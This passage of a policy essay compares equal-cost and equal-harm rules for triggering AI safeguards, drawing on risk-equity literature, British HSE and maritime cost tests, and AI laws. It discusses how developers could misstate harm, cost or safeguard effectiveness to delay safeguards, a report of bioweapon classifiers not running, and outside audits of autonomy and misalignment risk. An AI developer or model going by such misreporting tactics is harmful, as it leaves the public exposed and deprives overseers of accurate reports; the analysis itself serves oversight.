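Viscusi argued in *Risk Equity* (2000) that a government that spends the same amount per life saved in every area will save more lives and treat different kinds of risk fairly. He added that minorities would gain, because inefficient policies driven by politics put them at a disadvantage.

American spending on hazardous waste sites shows how much the cost of saving a life can differ. According to an Independent Institute review of Hamilton and Viscusi's research, the Environmental Protection Agency spends more than $100 million per expected life saved in some settings, while many other agencies spend $5 million to $30 million. If the next dollar saves as many lives as the average dollar, moving $100 million from those settings to the other agencies would give up at most one expected life and save between 3 and 20.

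*Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2023) proposes that agencies start with one value of a statistical life for everyone, about $11 million. This figure comes from how much people pay for small reductions in risk or accept for small increases. If 100,000 people would each pay $110 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11 million to prevent one expected death.

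People's own valuations vary a great deal with income, so a common value helps some more than others:

| Position among wage earners | Own value of a statistical life | Common value divided by own value |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | $5.5 million | 2.0 |
| Median | $12.0 million | 0.9 |
| 90th percentile | $34.8 million | 0.3 |

Using the same value of a statistical life for everyone favours low earners when somebody else pays for their safety. When they pay for it themselves, for example through higher car prices, regulations based on that value can make them buy more safety than they want. Kniesner and Viscusi therefore make an exception for policies whose beneficiaries bear the cost.

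The equal-cost rule meets Viscusi's standard if λ is the same in every domain and H counts every death at the same value. The rule is less fair for property losses, because it counts a dollar stolen from a rich person the same as a dollar stolen from a poor person, who is hurt more by the loss.

Kniesner and Viscusi also warn that making outcomes equal can be very inefficient. Orange County, North Carolina, had its old landfill on farmland and proposed putting the next one beside the suburbs to be fair to farmers. It dropped the plan after residents showed how much property tax the county would lose, since the site adjoined its most affluent development. The example supports their point, but it also illustrates a common complaint about cost tests. Land near rich people is worth more, so comparing costs will tend to send landfills to poorer areas.

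### When the people at risk don't share the benefit

Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, objects that cost-benefit analysis treats society as if it were a single person. A person may sensibly accept a risk to get something they want more, but if one person dies and others profit, the profit does not benefit the person who died.

Keating defends two stricter standards from American law for deaths and serious injuries. The safe-level standard, which applies to pesticide residue on food, requires removing every significant risk regardless of cost. The feasibility standard requires reducing significant risks as far as an industry can without endangering its long-term survival.

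Keating accepts cost-benefit reasoning for property that money can replace. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. The court allowed this, because losing the ship would have been worse, but it made the ship's owner pay for the damage.

Much cyber harm resembles the damage to the dock. A bank can refund stolen money, so on Keating's view the equal-cost rule would suit fraud, as long as somebody compensates the victims. Whether the savings from later cyber safeguards would cover that compensation depends on λ. In the invented example, moving the cyber trigger up from $1 billion has these effects:

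```
λ = 1:    new trigger $1.2 billion
          saves $79 million, victims lose another $72 million

λ = 0.5:  new trigger $2.4 billion
          saves $379 million, victims lose another $505 million
```

At λ = 1, the savings from waiting always cover the victims' additional losses, because a developer waits only while the safeguards cost more than the harm they would prevent. The savings may be smaller than those losses if λ is lower. Also, some cyberattacks, such as those that shut down hospitals, can kill people, so Keating's argument would require treating part of the cyber domain more strictly.

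Waisman (2025), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, concentrates on people who live with a danger and get little in return. In one example, pollution from power plants threatens 100,000 people who live on the fish they catch. A regulation would cut each person's risk of death from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000:

```
Benefit:  100,000 fishers × $100     = $10 million
Cost:     100,000 customers × $120   = $12 million
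```

The regulation fails a cost-benefit test. But these fishers neither buy electricity from the plants nor share the $12 million. Rejecting the regulation therefore leaves them with a higher chance of death so that others can save $120 each. Waisman argues that a net gain of $2 million is too small to justify this.

Waisman then spreads the same $12 million over a million customers. The regulation still fails the cost-benefit test, but each customer now pays only $12, while each fisher gains safety worth $100. A principle that compares individuals one by one would require the regulation.

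Comparing individuals has an obvious weakness, because almost any bill looks small if enough people share it. If 340 million people paid, the regulation could cost $1 billion in total and still cost each of them only about $3. A thousand such regulations would cost each person about $3,000 and save a thousand lives, at $1 billion per life. Waisman prefers the feasibility standard, which would at least stop spending before it endangered the industry.

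Waisman also objects that the value of a statistical life covers only the exposure of many people to a small risk and leaves out the loss to the person who dies. Adding that loss separately looks like double counting, since people pay to avoid the exposure because it might kill them. But if Waisman is right, estimates that value each death at $10 million are too low, and correcting them would matter far more for biological harm than for fraud.

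### Equal treatment of people or of domains

Fairness is owed to people, so an argument for protecting people equally doesn't automatically support treating domains equally. Adler (2008), in *Risk Equity: A New Proposal*, argues that regulators should judge fairness by how a policy changes people's whole lives, including their income, health and longevity. On that view, someone who faces more harm from one hazard and less from another may not be treated unfairly.

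Suppose two million people face a total of $10 million of biological harm and $10 million of cyber harm a year under the equal-harm rule. Under the equal-cost rule, they face $2 million of biological harm and $16 million of cyber harm. Whether the second outcome is less equal depends on who faces which risk:

| Who is at risk | Equal harm | Equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone faces both risks | $10 each | $9 each |
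| One million people face only biological harm | $10 each | $2 each |
| The other million face only cyber harm | $10 each | $16 each |

If everyone faces both risks, each rule protects everyone equally, but each person's expected harm is a dollar lower under the equal-cost rule. If the risks fall on different people, the equal-cost rule leaves one group with eight times as much expected harm as the other. In that case, the claim that domains should have equal limits has some merit.

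Even then, an equal limit for each domain protects people equally only if the same number of people are at risk in each. A billion dollars of harm is $200 each when spread over 5 million owners of small firms, but about $3 each when spread over 340 million people. Protecting people equally would require setting the limit per person at risk.

Cybercrime reaches almost everyone to some degree. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that individuals and businesses bear about equal losses. Insurers, customers and shareholders absorb part of what businesses lose, which spreads the harm further. But a small firm without insurance may lose everything in one attack, so a few people can still suffer most of the damage even when the risk is widely shared.

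A contagious biological attack could also reach almost anyone, including people in countries where the developer has few customers. Those people resemble Waisman's fishers because they face the danger but may gain little from the model. Places with weak health systems would probably suffer most. Chemical attacks and non-contagious biological attacks would be more local. Koessler and colleagues suggest that limits on AI risk may have to count harm anywhere in the world, including harm to people outside the developer's market.

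A worldwide loss of control would threaten everyone. Smaller incidents would mostly affect organisations that gave an AI system access to their computers, along with their customers. The organisations at least get some benefit from the system, but their customers may not know about it.

A severe pandemic and a worldwide loss of control therefore threaten largely the same people, so protecting people equally gives little reason to set the same harm limit for both. The case for equal limits is stronger for cyber, where losses are more concentrated. But most of those losses are financial, and Keating accepts a cost test for financial losses if victims are compensated. Fairness is a stronger reason to protect people who face irreparable harm without sharing in the benefit than to give every domain the same H*.

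### What a developer could misreport

Under the equal-harm rule, a developer can delay safeguards by understating expected harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds create an incentive to do this, and that it is easy because risk estimates are uncertain and subjective. If a developer reports half the true expected harm, its safeguards start when that harm reaches $2 billion instead of $1 billion. With harm doubling every six months, they start six months late, which saves the developer up to $300 million in the cyber example.

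Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much wording can matter near a threshold. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version also gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company exceeded a factor of two overall. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest best guess, but readers needed to know about that doubt because the company's threshold was a doubling.

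The equal-cost rule gives a developer more ways to delay. Since the trigger is K/(λe), it can overstate the cost of safeguards and understate their effectiveness, as well as understating the harm it compares with the trigger. In the biology example:

```
True trigger:                  50 / (0.5 × 0.8)   = $125 million
Report twice the cost:         100 / (0.5 × 0.8)  = $250 million
Also halve effectiveness:      100 / (0.5 × 0.4)  = $500 million
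Also report half the harm:     true harm at start = $1 billion
```

Three misstatements, each by a factor of two, delay the safeguards by 18 months, and none would look outrageous given how uncertain the estimates are.

Honest errors often cancel, but a developer trying to delay safeguards will push every estimate in the same direction. The earlier error factors of 10 for harm, 3 for cost and 2 for effectiveness combine to 14 if the errors are independent, but to 60 if they are deliberate. With harm doubling every six months, a developer could delay safeguards by about 20 months under the equal-harm rule and 35 months under the equal-cost rule.

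Once safeguards are running, a developer has the opposite incentive, to overstate their effectiveness. Suppose a model would cause $1 billion of harm without safeguards, and safeguards remove 80% of it. A developer that claims 95% would report only $50 million of remaining harm instead of $200 million, and might avoid a stricter release condition. A regulator could make these incentives work against each other by requiring the developer to use the same effectiveness figure to decide when safeguards must start and which release conditions apply. A developer that claimed its safeguards removed only 40% of harm, so that it could start them later, would also have to report that 60% remained.

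A developer can also overstate effectiveness by accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Tests of how well a classifier resists attack cannot find this fault, because they don't check whether the classifier runs on all traffic. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though it still put the risk no higher than "low".

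Only the developer holds most of the data an auditor would need. For restricted access to cyber tools, Anterola and colleagues list the share of bad applicants who pass identity checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how often criminals take over approved accounts. An auditor would also have to look for people who obtain access through someone else. Checking the equal-harm rule would require some of this data too if harm depends on the release condition, but checking K would require further records of refused work, computing and staff time.

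Current law does little to help regulators compare these figures across companies. Anterola and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, rather than for missing a shared standard. A company could therefore adopt a high estimate of its own costs and comply with the resulting threshold.

### When a better safeguard brings an earlier trigger

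Even an honest developer may have mixed feelings about improving its safeguards under the equal-cost rule. If engineers halve the cost of the biological package from $50 million to $25 million a year, its trigger falls from $125 million to $62.5 million. The developer has to start six months earlier, which costs $12.5 million, but after the original start date it saves $25 million a year, so it recovers the extra cost in six months. More generally, halving the cost pays for itself in the time harm takes to double, so the incentive to improve is weaker where harm grows slowly.

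An improvement in effectiveness can leave the developer worse off. Suppose the autonomy package still costs $200 million a year but now removes 80% of harm instead of 40%:

```
Old trigger:   200 / (0.5 × 0.4) = $1 billion
New trigger:   200 / (0.5 × 0.8) = $500 million
```

The developer starts six months earlier, spends another $100 million, and saves nothing later. The public gains a great deal, but a developer that cares only about its own costs would prefer not to find the improvement, or not to report it.

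The equal-harm rule doesn't create this problem. Its trigger stays at H* even if K or e changes, so a developer keeps the whole saving from a cheaper safeguard. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that regulation based on risk thresholds leaves companies free to choose their safety measures and rewards them for finding better ones.

But a fixed harm limit can leave a very cheap safeguard unused. If the biological package cost only $5 million a year, its equal-cost trigger would be $12.5 million. The equal-harm rule would still wait until expected harm reached $1 billion, about three years later:

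```
Cost of starting at the equal-cost trigger:  3.16 years × 5            = $16 million
Harm averted by then:                        0.8 × (1,000 − 12.5)/1.386 = $570 million
```

The equal-cost rule has the advantage that its thresholds tighten as safeguards improve, but developers control much of the research that would tighten them. A regulator could reduce this problem by basing K and e on the best safeguard known in the industry. A company could then no longer delay its trigger by neglecting a technique that a rival had published, though all companies might still invest too little in finding new ones.

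### Ways to check the numbers

Outside estimates are the most direct remedy. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' figures, require external assessors, or produce their own estimates. An estimate made by either companies or governments alone will miss something important, because companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences.

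Having separate assessors estimate the five stages of a biological attack makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but only if the assessors are independent. If all five assessors shade their estimates down by 20%, the product falls by two-thirds:

```
0.8^5 = 0.33
```

Some outside assessment of autonomy risk already exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of AI agents that developers use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. The terms of such work affect how much it can reveal. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who see only a developer's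 report can find poor reasoning, but they are much less likely to discover that a classifier was never switched on.

METR had much greater access for its November assessment of research at Anthropic, and the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings, so readers could learn how much important evidence was missing even though they couldn't examine it. Reviewers could apply the same approach to costs by inspecting confidential records and publishing a range for K.

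Published cost rules would leave less to the developer's judgement. A regulator could set a common λ and values for an hour of lost work, a refused research task and a statistical life. Developers would then report quantities, such as hours and refusals, and multiply them by the public prices. Auditors can check a count of refusals against logs more easily than they can check a company's claim that its safeguards cost society $600 million. Because the prices would be averages, they would be badly wrong for some refusals, but every company would make the same error.

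Publishing the prices would also let people object to them. In a 2003 analysis of air pollution rules, the EPA valued the lives of people over 65 at 37% less than those of younger people. Kniesner and Viscusi report that critics called this the "senior death discount", and the agency abandoned it. An AI developer that privately used a low value for some victims would face no such protest.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). Regulators could require similar openness about cost and effectiveness. Participants in a public consultation accompanying the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* generally agreed that multiple stakeholders should set thresholds, which is a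 reason to let people other than developers and regulators influence the prices.

Scheduled revisions would reduce the penalty for improving a safeguard. If a regulator updated K and e once a year, a developer that found a more effective safeguard in March wouldn't face an earlier trigger until the next revision. However, the public may wait up to a year for protection that is already worthwhile. Estimates of harm should be updated more often, with every major model, because harm that doubles every six months quadruples between yearly reviews.

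Fixed dates would also make it harder for a developer to raise its cost estimates just as a model approaches a threshold. A regulator could let developers tighten a threshold at any time but require them to wait for the scheduled date and an outside check before loosening it.

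## Combining a limit on harm with a cost test

British safety regulators refuse to accept some risks, whatever it would cost to reduce them, and apply a cost test to the rest. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out this scheme in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A similar scheme for AI would cap expected harm in each domain and use the equal-cost rule below the cap.

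### The British scheme

HSE arrived at its scheme by considering the flaws in simpler ones. A fixed limit gives everyone the same protection, but regulators tend to base it on worst cases and can end up requiring safety measures that cost disproportionately much. A pure comparison of costs and benefits doesn't limit the risk any one person might face. A rule that always requires the best technology ignores cost, so a furniture workshop, for example, might have to be as clean as a medicine factory.

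The combined scheme sorts risks into three regions:

| Region | Yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, though employers must still take reasonable steps |

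These limits protect individuals. HSE has another limit for large accidents. It considers the risk intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is above 1 in 5,000. It based this limit on Canvey Island, a cluster of installations on the Thames where ministers had judged the risks remaining after improvements to be barely tolerable.

AI needs something closer to the second kind of limit, because a limit on individual risk does little to restrain a danger spread thinly over a whole population. At $10 million per death, $1 billion of expected yearly harm spread over 340 million people gives each person a 1 in 3.4 million risk of dying each year, which HSE would call broadly acceptable. If everyone faced the public limit of 1 in 10,000, 34,000 people would die each year.

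HSE admits that its upper limits on individual risk "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, even miners and quarry workers had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 14,600, far below the limit for workers. HSE also allows exceptions, such as letting emergency crews briefly face an intolerable risk to save lives.

HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of the general limit for the public. HSE uses this stricter limit because blocking unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing neighbourhood safe. By the same logic, an AI developer could hold an unreleased model to a stricter limit than one that millions of people already rely on.

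### What "grossly disproportionate" means

The cost test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer can decline a safety measure only by proving that this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so a measure is still compulsory if the sacrifice only slightly outweighs the risk.

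In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing a death at about £1 million, and at twice that if the cause was cancer. A machine guard that cost £1.2 million per death prevented would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but an employer would struggle to argue that its cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Nobody has fixed the point at which disproportion becomes gross. UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, notes that HSE's guidelines always require gross disproportion but never define "gross". They suggest looking at what others did in similar circumstances. In many cases the question doesn't arise, because HSE expects employers to start with established good practice whatever their own risk estimates show.

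HSE is more specific about which costs count. An employer may include lost productivity, but not the extra cost of a deluxe measure where a standard one would do. A similar rule for AI would prevent one way of inflating K. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also from HSE, adds that if a measure shifts risk onto other people, their added risk counts against its benefits. If this applied to AI, the benefit of a filter that sent attackers to another company's model would be only the net reduction in harm.

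Gross disproportion means a λ above 1 in the equal-cost rule, provided H already values deaths at the official figure. The scheme is still current. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors and moving the framework to web pages, but doesn't intend to change the principles.

### Cost per death averted at sea

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, puts a number on the cost test. Its formal safety assessment identifies hazards, estimates their risks, lists possible measures and compares their costs and benefits before recommending any. As in Britain, some risks are intolerable and others negligible, and the cost test applies to those in between. Analysts calculate the cost per death averted in two ways:

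```
Gross cost = cost of the measure / deaths averted
Net cost   = (cost of the measure − economic benefits) / deaths averted

A $12 million fire system that averts 2 deaths and $4 million of damage:
Gross: 12 / 2       = $6 million per death averted
Net:   (12 − 4) / 2 = $4 million per death averted
```

This invented fire system would fail both tests under the IMO's old criterion of $3 million but pass both at $8.7 million, the figure proposed in Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024). IACS is an association of the societies that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. The IMO has since revised its guidelines, and DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)* lists an updated cost-benefit threshold among the changes.

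The proposed increase equals about 22 years of growth at 5%. Germany and IACS say the figures should rise every year, either by roughly 5% or by a formula based on social indicators. If a developer's safety policy set a fixed dollar price for each death averted, the developer would have to update it too, or the cost test would become less protective as incomes rose.

If H values a death at $10 million, the old criterion corresponds to λ = 0.3 and the proposed one to λ = 0.87. Both figures include the injuries that usually accompany fatal accidents. For deaths alone, the proposal halves the price per death to $4.35 million, or λ = 0.44.

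Germany and IACS recommend testing a measure on its gross cost first, because the net cost depends on an extra set of uncertain estimates, and an analyst who favours a measure can lower its net cost by finding more economic benefits. They also warn that ranking measures by cost per death averted favours those that achieve little. A $10,000 measure that averts 0.01 deaths costs $1 million per death averted, so it ranks above a $20 million measure that averts five deaths at $4 million each. Both pass a limit of $8.7 million per death averted, but a regulator who adopted only the top-ranked measure would prevent hardly any deaths. AI developers could make the same mistake by adopting only cheap filters that prevent little harm.

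Shipping regulators have used this method for decades. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) lists more than 15 studies, on subjects from cruise ships to container fires. Several in the 2000s led to safer bulk carriers, and according to IACS, later papers showed that the risk fell as expected. AI regulators would find it much harder to check their results, at least for catastrophes that have never happened.

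### The combined rule for AI

With x for yearly spending and R(x) for the harm that remains, as before, and L for the limit on that harm, the combined rule is:

```
Minimise      the sum over domains of   xᵢ + λRᵢ(xᵢ)
subject to    Rᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ Lᵢ               in every domain
```

To solve it, attach a price μ to each limit and add μᵢ(Rᵢ − Lᵢ) to the total. If each further dollar averts less harm than the last, the best level of spending in any domain that gets some is where:

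```
1 + (λ + μᵢ) × Rᵢ′(xᵢ) = 0

Cost of averting one more dollar of harm = −1/Rᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ + μᵢ

μᵢ = 0 if harm is below the limit
μᵢ ≥ 0 if harm is at the limit
```

Marginal costs are therefore equal in every domain where the limit doesn't bind, as under the ordinary equal-cost rule. Where the limit does bind, the developer pays more than λ to avert the last dollar of harm, and the difference, μ, is the price of the limit. If a regulator loosened the limit by one dollar, the developer would save λ + μ and allow one more dollar of harm, which the rule values at λ, for a net gain of μ.

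For the timing of a package, the rule becomes very simple:

```
Trigger = the lower of L and K/(λe)
```

With a limit of $1 billion and λ = 0.5, the three-domain example comes out as follows:

| | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger without a limit | $125 million | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Trigger with a $1 billion limit | $125 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost per dollar averted at the trigger | $0.50 | $1.20 | $0.50 |
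| Price of the limit (μ) | 0 | $0.70 | 0 |

The limit moves only the cyber trigger, which reverses the cyber half of the earlier switch between rules. It therefore costs $379 million and averts $505 million of harm, an average of 75 cents per dollar of harm averted. Averting the first dollar, just as harm reaches the limit, costs $1.20. The cost per dollar falls to 50 cents at the point where harm would have reached $2.4 billion.

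Whether the limit is worth having depends on how much weight a dollar of harm gets. At λ = 0.5, the $505 million is worth only about $252 million, so the limit has a net cost of $126 million. Someone who counts a dollar of harm as a full dollar would see a net gain of $126 million and would view the limit mostly as a correction to a λ that was too low.

A developer could also avert the same amount of harm without a limit, by raising λ from 0.5 to 0.85 in every domain. All three packages would then start 4.6 months earlier:

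```
Extra cost:    0.383 years × (50 + 600 + 200)  = $325 million
Harm averted:  30 (biology) + 356 (cyber) + 119 (autonomy)

= $505 million
```

The limit costs $54 million more than this because all the extra protection goes to cyber, where protection is most expensive. Society pays that $54 million to guarantee a ceiling on harm in each domain. People who think nobody should bear unlimited risk for other people's benefit may find it cheap, but someone who cares only about total harm should raise λ instead.

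The limit also has no effect if λ is high enough. In the example, it binds only while λ is below 1.2. Suppose a regulator followed the British approach and treated costs as grossly disproportionate once they exceeded three times the benefits, a factor chosen only for illustration. The triggers would fall to about $21 million in biology, $400 million in cyber and $167 million in autonomy, all well under $1 billion. A demanding cost test may be one reason limits such as HSE's rarely bind.

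### What a limit adds when estimates are poor

A limit on harm still protects against bad cost figures. If a developer doubled its estimate of K for cyber and halved its estimate of e, the equal-cost trigger would rise from $2.4 billion to $9.6 billion, but with the limit, safeguards would still start at $1 billion. If the developer also reported only half the true harm, safeguards would start at $2 billion of true harm with the limit and $19.2 billion without it. A regulator who can check only one number should therefore check the harm estimate, since the limit keeps errors in K and e from doing much damage.

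Poor harm estimates are a bigger problem. Suppose the 90% interval for cyber harm extends a factor of ten in each direction. To be 95% sure that true harm is below $1 billion, the developer has to act when its central estimate reaches $100 million:

```
Cost per dollar averted at the trigger:  600 / (0.5 × 100)            = $12
Extra cost compared with $2.4 billion:   2.29 years × 600             = $1.4 billion
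Extra harm averted:                      0.5 × (2,400 − 100) / 1.386  = $830 million
```

A precautionary limit can therefore cost much more than the harm it prevents, at least if the central estimate is about right. HSE still favours stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially where the damage would be irreversible. This supports a wide safety margin more strongly for biology or autonomy than for most cyber harm.

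### When safeguards can't hold the line

The limit applies to the harm people actually face, so expected harm can reach it again after safeguards start. Cyber safeguards that begin when expected harm is $1 billion cut it to $500 million, but it returns to the limit six months later. Autonomy safeguards remove only 40% of expected harm, so it reaches the limit again after 4.4 months. Biology safeguards start early and are effective, so expected harm doesn't reach the limit until 32 months after they start.

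The developer then needs a stronger response. If it has nothing else for autonomy, it must withhold the model, which in the earlier example cost society $3 billion a year in lost use:

```
Extra cost of withholding:   3 − 0.2   = $2.8 billion a year
Extra harm averted:                      $1 billion a year
Cost per dollar averted:     2.8 / 1   = $2.80

Trigger for withholding without a limit:
2.8 / (0.5 × 0.6) = $9.3 billion of harm before safeguards
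```

With the limit, the developer withholds the model when harm before safeguards reaches $1.67 billion, about 15 months sooner than without the limit. Withholding the model for those months costs $3.5 billion and averts $3.3 billion of harm. The main expense of a harm limit is therefore withholding the model once the first safeguards are no longer enough, rather than starting those safeguards earlier. A developer that adopts a limit because the earlier safeguards look affordable may be tempted to drop it when it has to withhold the model.

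In Britain, HSE would consider a ban at that point. It has kept an old ban on making or using 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain, partly because good alternatives exist. Alternatives also matter when an AI model is withheld, since the cost of withholding it depends on how well people can manage with an older or safer one.

### What AI rules say about cost

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator can set two risk thresholds, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does, instead of setting a looser limit where safeguards are expensive. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable. Between the two thresholds, developers must reduce risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

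A looser limit lets people in an expensive domain face more risk, with no maximum that holds regardless of cost. With two thresholds, cost affects how much effort the developer must make to reduce risk, but not the maximum risk anyone may face. This approach is close to the combined rule. Koessler and colleagues note that it may encourage continuous improvement, but that critics find it vague and blame it for excessive caution and less innovation. Publishing a value for λ would remove much of the vagueness.

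Since they want risk thresholds only to inform decisions for now, they also suggest softer limits. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to stop the project. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate. That flexibility is reasonable while the estimates are poor, but it gives up the main advantage of a limit, which is that nobody can argue it away when it becomes inconvenient.

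European law allows either approach. The AI Act requires measures against systemic risk from general-purpose models to be proportionate to the risks and to consider their severity and probability, as Koessler and colleagues point out. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies must leave a margin for error below the risk levels they set, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. This works like a harm limit, but each company chooses its own level. The code doesn't specify how much a company should spend to avert a given amount of harm.

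California's SB 53 gives developers even more discretion. It requires large developers to publish their thresholds and safeguards, but sets no maximum probability and no test of whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Courts might eventually read a cost test into New York's proposed standard of "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, as British courts did with the words "reasonably practicable".

Company policies deal more with competitors than with cost. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was revising in August 2026, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.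 The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework made the company's adoption of some protections depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The argument for such clauses is sound, because the equal-cost trigger rises when attackers can switch models. But a limit that moves whenever a rival behaves badly does little to limit harm. HSE's upper limit has no exception for a factory whose competitors are equally dangerous.

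Companies have also weighed benefits against risks without giving numbers. Google's 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, allowed it to proceed despite a material risk of harm only if "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". This requirement favours safety, as gross disproportion does, but it compares the benefits of the whole technology with its risks. A company could therefore release a very useful model that lacks a cheap safeguard, because the benefits would outweigh the risks with or without it. Under the British test, the company would have to justify leaving the safeguard out.

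None of these laws or policies sets a common level of expected harm across CBRN, cyber and autonomy, or a common cost per unit of risk reduced. A regulator applying the combined rule would have to choose both L and λ.
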